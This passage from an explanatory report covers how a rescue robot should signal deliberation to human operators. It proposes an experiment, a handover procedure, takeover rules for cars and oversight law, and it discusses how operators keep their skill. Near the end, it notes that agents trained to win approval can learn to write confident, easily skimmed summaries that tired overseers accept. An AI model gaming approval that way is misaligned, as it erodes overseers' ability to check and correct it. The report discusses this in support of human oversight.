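At the slab, the robot could state its plan along with one reason to doubt it: "Reverse to side passage. Passage last checked 40 minutes ago." An operator who knows about the water would then easily see where to object. No experiment has tested this kind of message.

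### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to separate "I am deliberating" from "I am uncertain" in a joint physical task. These are different messages, because a robot can compare two safe routes without much doubt about either, or drive at a gap with little confidence and without comparing anything. Bector and colleagues came closest when they tested robot-arm movements, but their viewers watched videos instead of working with the robot and could not choose "deliberating" as an answer. The same ambiguity appears in earlier work cited in their paper, where pauses made an arm look either uncertain or as though it was reconsidering.

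An experiment could have people guide a robot through a mock tunnel. At certain obstacles, the robot would stop for 30 seconds and send one of four messages, chosen at random.

| | No mention of doubt | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deliberation | "Holding still." | "Holding still. Not sure which route is safe." |
| Deliberation | "Holding still. Comparing routes." | "Holding still. Comparing routes. Not sure which is safe." |

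The wait would always be the same length, so it could not explain any difference in how participants react to the messages. The robot would then propose a plan from the same set, whichever message it had sent. Half of the plans would be bad, and for some of these the participant would have information that the robot lacked, such as a map showing a flooded passage. Participants could accept the plan, question it or overrule it. Half of the participants would learn beforehand what the messages mean, as a real operator would.

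The main result would be the gap between how often people accept good plans and how often they accept bad ones. The researchers should also record whether people tell the robot what they know while it is still waiting, and whether they move away from places it might drive into. A trust questionnaire would be worth including, but the researchers should not use it to decide which message is best.

If "comparing routes" made people accept more plans, both good and bad, they would be taking deliberation as a sign of quality. If it made them accept fewer bad plans and just as many good ones, it would be prompting them to check. If it had the same effects as "not sure which route is safe", people would probably be taking both sentences to mean the same thing. The version with both sentences would show whether admitting doubt cancels any extra trust that deliberation creates.

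Such a study would have to be much larger than the drone search. Suppose one message reduces the share of bad plans that people accept from 55% to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d around an average rate p, a standard approximation is

judgements per message = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the experiment would need 400 judgements of bad plans for each message, or 1,600 for all four. If each person made eight of these judgements, that would take 200 people, or more if people tended to repeat their own choices.

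## How should a team work while the machine deliberates and afterwards?

Even after a clear message, the team has to wait a minute while the robot deliberates. Someone has to decide whether the robot may move, who may overrule it, and what happens if the operator is busy and nobody replies. The procedure below is a suggestion for the tunnel, based partly on the rules for cars that ask their drivers to take over. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

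### A minute at the slab

The robot stops three metres short of the slab, folds its arm and reports an unfamiliar obstacle. It needs no permission to stop. Engineers have to choose this holding action in advance, as cached behaviour, because a robot that had to deliberate about how to wait would have nothing safe to do in the meantime. Standing still isn't safe everywhere, so the robot should first back up to the last stretch it crossed without trouble if the roof above it is cracked too.

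While the robot compares its options, the operator can wait, which is sensible if they know nothing that the robot doesn't. They can tell it something new, such as that a medical team has set up in the side passage, and leave the choice to the robot. They can redirect it by ruling out an option or changing the criterion, which is an example of directability. Or they can take over and drive by camera. Only taking over transfers control. To avoid both of them trying to drive, or neither, the robot should keep control until the operator accepts it, and then say "You have control" to confirm.

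After 60 seconds the robot states its best plan. It should start without an answer only if it can undo the first step. It can undo a short reverse along a floor it has just crossed, so it announces the move, waits ten seconds and goes unless someone objects. It can't undo lifting the slab, so it needs an explicit yes and treats silence as no. It also has to ask before lifting, because if an agent asks after an irreversible action, "the interaction is notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026).

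The robot may also run out of time before it finds a good plan. The agent in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* gives control back to its fast policy when planning takes too long, but a robot that did this at the slab would drive under it. The robot should instead hold its position and ask for help.

| Stage | What the robot does | What the operator can do | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
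| Signal | Stops and sends its message | Order a retreat | Robot | It holds |
| Deliberation, up to 60 seconds | Holds and compares options | Wait, inform, redirect or take over | Robot, within the operator's limits | It goes on comparing |
| Proposal | Names a plan and one reason to doubt it | Accept, question or overrule | Operator | After 10 seconds it starts a step it can undo, and no other |
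| No good plan | Holds and asks for help | Take over or order a retreat | Operator | After three minutes it backs out slowly along its own track |
| Action | Follows the plan and reports any change | Stop it at any time | Robot | It continues to the next safe stopping point |
| Return to routine | Reports that normal driving has resumed | Ask for a further hold | Robot | It drives as usual |

The times are only examples. An operator who looks after several robots will often fail to answer, so the last column matters as much as the others. Anyone nearby, including the rescuer walking behind the robot, should be able to stop it, for example with a button on its back, but only the operator should be able to approve a step the robot can't undo. Before reversing, the robot should sound a tone and check that the track is clear.

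The closing message is easy to forget. Without it, the operator can't tell whether the old expectations apply again, and the team loses some of its common ground.

### How long the robot can take

A minute is a long time for a robot to deliberate, especially if it is moving. Lu and colleagues cite measurements in which robot policies made 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second when they wrote out their reasoning, while the same architecture on the same hardware made 3 to 4 a second when it didn't. In Lu and colleagues' own models for tabletop tasks and driving, producing the text took 53% to 70% of the time for each decision.

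A robot that reasons in text takes 2 to 3.3 seconds per decision, compared with about 0.3 seconds for one that doesn't. The delay hardly matters in the tunnel search. At 10 centimetres a second, the robot travels 20 to 33 centimetres between decisions, which it can allow for by keeping its distance. Once it has stopped, it can fit 18 to 30 rounds of reasoning into its 60 seconds.

Suppose the robot and a rescuer are carrying a stretcher at one metre a second. The robot would cover two to three metres between decisions. If the rescuer stumbled, the robot would still be acting on what it saw two steps earlier. It also can't announce that it will deliberate for a minute, because the rescuer is holding the other end, and even an abrupt stop could pull them over.

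In fast shared work, the team has to deliberate mostly before the lift or at agreed stopping points. In between, the robot needs a cached response that is safe for both teammates, such as slowing down gradually and lowering the stretcher. Its signal also has to be short, either a tone or a single word like "lowering". The robot can start comparing options only once the stretcher is on the ground.

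These rates can improve. Lu and colleagues mention a newer way of producing actions that leaves reasoning policies only 1.4 times slower. A robot can also write its reasoning while it moves, but that text comes too late to guide the current movement. Faster models would still leave the other delay, the time a person needs to respond.

### Calling on a driver

Engineers have tested this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves on motorways but sometimes need the driver to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can control a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The details here come from the version that took effect in January 2023. A Council of the EU document lists further amendments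 on the agenda of the UN's vehicle forum for June 2026.

The regulation calls the request to the driver a transition demand. For something unplanned, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, the car must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It then keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not normally stop just to wait for the driver. It must give a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights, brakes fairly gently and comes to a standstill. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

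For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. At 130 km/h, or about 36 metres a second, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. With normal braking limited to 4 m/s², it then needs at least

v² / 2a = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

to stop. If it holds its speed while it waits, it has to call the driver at least 520 metres ahead. In the same way, the tunnel robot's holding action and time limit have to fit into the distance it has left.

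The car also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and it treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two kinds of sign have confirmed their availability in the last 30 seconds. When it demands that the driver take over, it switches off any film on its built-in screen. A driver who responds by taking hold of the wheel, without steering or braking, gets control only after the system has confirmed that they are attentive. A remote robot could similarly ask its operator to confirm what the camera shows before it hands over control.

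### How long people need

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 published cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

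The average is a poor guide for a designer because the distribution has a long tail of slow responses. Response times also vary with traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But reports from four manufacturers covering 1,143 takeovers give an average of 1.14 seconds, so results from simulators may not carry over to real cars.

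Liang and colleagues propose to set the time available, which they call the time budget, separately for each situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to react, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds to complete the manoeuvre safely. Too long a budget also causes trouble, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

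These figures are probably a minimum for the tunnel operator. A driver sits in the car, sees the road and has driven for years. The operator may be talking on the radio when the request arrives, and then has to understand a hanging slab through one camera. Their first touch of the controls would also be weak evidence that they had understood it. The ten-second wait before a short reverse may be enough for an operator who is already watching, but not for one who has just looked up.

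### A handover and a notice

A transition demand and a deliberation signal require different responses from a person, though they can look alike because both interrupt when the machine has reached something difficult.

| | Notice of deliberation | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The robot | The operator, after accepting it |
| What the operator has to do | Nothing, unless they know something useful | Take control before the deadline |
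| If nobody answers | The robot finishes comparing and takes no irreversible step | The robot goes to a safe state and stays there |
| What ends it | A chosen plan or the time limit | The operator gives control back |

An operator who mistakes a notice that the robot is deliberating for a handover will take the controls and interrupt its planning. The opposite mistake is worse, because if the robot needs the operator to drive but the operator thinks it is only considering its options, nobody deals with the slab. The two messages should therefore sound different and begin with different words, such as "Comparing options" and "Take control".

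The robot may also hand over control after a notice if it finds no acceptable plan. The notice is still useful in that case, because it gives the operator up to a minute to look at the scene first. Research on takeovers can't show how much this helps, because it studies requests to take control that come without an earlier notice.

### What the law asks for

Regulation No. 157 requires the car to show the driver whether the system is on, whether it has failed, and when it is demanding a takeover, stopping, making an emergency manoeuvre or changing lanes. None of these signals shows how the system chooses its actions. A car could reason about a strange obstacle for several seconds without telling the driver and still comply, as long as it didn't need the driver.

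UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle forum approved broader rules for automated driving in June, but they are not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, No. 185, which fails if more than a fifth of them do. The earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, says that a system that depends on a human fallback must check that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds.

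Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This legal category includes AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated machinery. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and intervene in, reverse or override what the system does. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

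US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is more direct about status, though it covers weapons and so wouldn't apply to a rescue robot. The January 2023 version requires that the interface be easy for trained operators to understand and give them feedback on the system's status, and that they have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander set, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This is close to the rule for the robot that runs out of time.

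Neither text requires a system to disclose that it is deliberating. A provider could reasonably use a deliberation signal to help meet Article 14, because an operator who doesn't know that the robot has dropped its usual response may find it hard to notice an anomaly. "Status" in the directive could also include deliberation, but a plain "active" light might be enough to meet the requirement, and neither text resolves this ambiguity.

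They also differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, while the directive is internal policy that the department can revise without asking Congress. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since become law.

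Making the operator approve everything would not help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people in the loop, who approve each decision, from people on the loop, who watch and step in when something unusual happens. It argues that people cannot approve each action when an agent plans and acts through a long task. The tunnel operator is on the loop while the robot drives past ordinary rubble. A deliberation signal can bring them into the loop for the one decision where they may know better than the robot.

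### When the new response becomes routine

Suppose the robot reverses successfully, and that night the engineers add the manoeuvre to its training data. At the next hanging slab, the robot backs away at once, without pausing or sending a message, because the obstacle is no longer unfamiliar. This may well be better driving, but it could endanger the rescuer, who is standing two metres behind the robot and expects it to stay still for a minute before reversing, as it did the day before.

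The stored response also rests on very little evidence. Fifty successes at ordinary rubble piles let the operator put the failure rate below about 6%. With a single success, the operator can rule out only failure rates above 95% for reversing, because the chance of one success, 1 − p, is below 5% only when the failure rate p is above 95%.

The team would be sensible to treat a new response as provisional. For the first ten uses, say, the robot could announce "New routine: reversing from loose lining" before it moves, even though it isn't deliberating. The team would also hear about the change at the start of the shift. Neither idea has been tested, but there is related work on how a team can catch up with a machine.

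*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the debriefing that military teams hold after a mission for a person and an AI agent building a house together in Minecraft. In the military debriefing, team members review events separately and then together, and typically classify each error as one of perception, decision-making or execution. The Minecraft version replays the mission from the person's viewpoint, from the agent's and from above, and a language model answers questions using the agent's logs and notes on how the agent works.

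At the slab, the robot might have misjudged the height of the gap, picked a flooded passage, or chosen well and then scraped the wall. These three kinds of error would need different repairs. To tell them apart, the team needs a log that records which process controlled each movement. Gu and colleagues record this for an agent with fixed rules by saving the active branch of its decision tree. They present a design, not evidence that debriefing improves teamwork. They also cite an earlier study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate, so the team should check such explanations against the replay.

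A debrief covers what has already happened. The operator also needs to know when to step in next time. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, looked for short clips of an agent that would teach people this. In their model, a person can stop the agent at any moment and take over for a fixed number of steps, at a cost. Roughly, stopping it pays when

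expected reward with the person in control − expected reward with the agent in control > cost of taking over

The person can't work this out without knowing where the agent performs badly. To choose the clips, the researchers trained a small model on each candidate set and tested how well it predicted what the agent did elsewhere:

score = average of log P(the agent's actual action)

A model trained only on rubble clips might give the robot's real action a probability of 0.9 at an ordinary rubble pile but 0.1 at a hanging slab, for a score of −1.20 across these two test situations. If a clip of the slab raises the probability at the slab to 0.8, the score improves to −0.16.

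Menkes and colleagues tested this with 160 people and a simulated car that drove well in three lanes of a motorway and badly in the leftmost one. Participants watched five clips of the car driving and then chose, from pairs of paused scenes, the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a high-scoring set of clips did better than those who had seen a low-scoring set (p = 0.02). Every group saw clips, and nobody had to stop a moving car, so the study shows that the choice of clips matters, but not how much watching clips helps.

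The score is less useful for unfamiliar situations because it is an average over the test situations. If only one situation in 200 contained a slab, a set of clips could score well without showing one. For the morning briefing, the engineers should include a clip of whatever changed overnight.

The team can also revise the robot's picture of the world together. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025), a team describes a task as a set of situations and actions, then repeatedly looks for flaws in that description. The team first lists each action's possible consequences, then questions the conditions the action depends on and the results it should have, and finally asks more broadly what the description leaves out. For the new response, the team might notice that "reverse to side passage" assumes a dry passage and an empty track behind the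 robot. In tests on an imagined Mars mission, the improvement levelled off after about six rounds.

However, ChatGPT suggested the new situations and actions in that study, and one of the researchers narrowed them down. The results show how well the revised models could plan, but not whether a human teammate became better at predicting the robot, as the rescuer standing behind it needs to do.

### Keeping the overseer in practice

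All of this assumes an operator who can still judge a plan when the signal comes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current AI agents undermines that judgment, because agents produce plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than people can review them, and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a better machine leaves its operator with less practice for the cases it can't handle.

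Training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, an agent can learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The tunnel robot could develop a similar fault in a single night if its engineers store a new response because the operator approved it. A response approved carelessly at the end of a long shift would then become a habit. The engineers should check how the plan turned out and have someone who wasn't on that shift review it.

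The evidence in this position paper is uneven. It draws on long-standing research on automation, but for AI agents it relies partly on users' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search engine's results, but they have to authorise an agent's actions. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly an operator's judgement declines, and nobody appears to have measured this for people who supervise a deliberating robot.

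Their remedies fall partly to developers and partly to the organisations that use the agents. Several would fit the tunnel:

- The operator names a route before seeing the robot's proposal, so that the robot's choice doesn't become the starting point for their own.
- The robot needs explicit approval before a consequential step, such as lifting the slab.
- Operators regularly drive a stretch by hand, and they rotate and take breaks.
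- Trainers plant known errors in the robot's plans to see whether operators catch them.
- Managers check whether operators approve plans faster and faster while the plans get more complicated.

Having the operator choose first takes only a few seconds, since the operator is waiting anyway, but people in the hiring experiment also chose first and still deferred too much to the AI. Planted errors belong in drills, because a false plan during a rescue could hurt someone. Mitchell and colleagues concede that monitoring people in this way is workplace surveillance, and that operators may learn to score well on the measure instead of paying attention.

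The better a robot learns, the more its operators need practice, because it will meet fewer unfamiliar things as it stores more responses. An operator who handled three deliberation signals a day in the first week may see one a month by the end of the year. A monthly drill with a slab hung from a training-ground roof would at least double how often the operator goes through the procedure.
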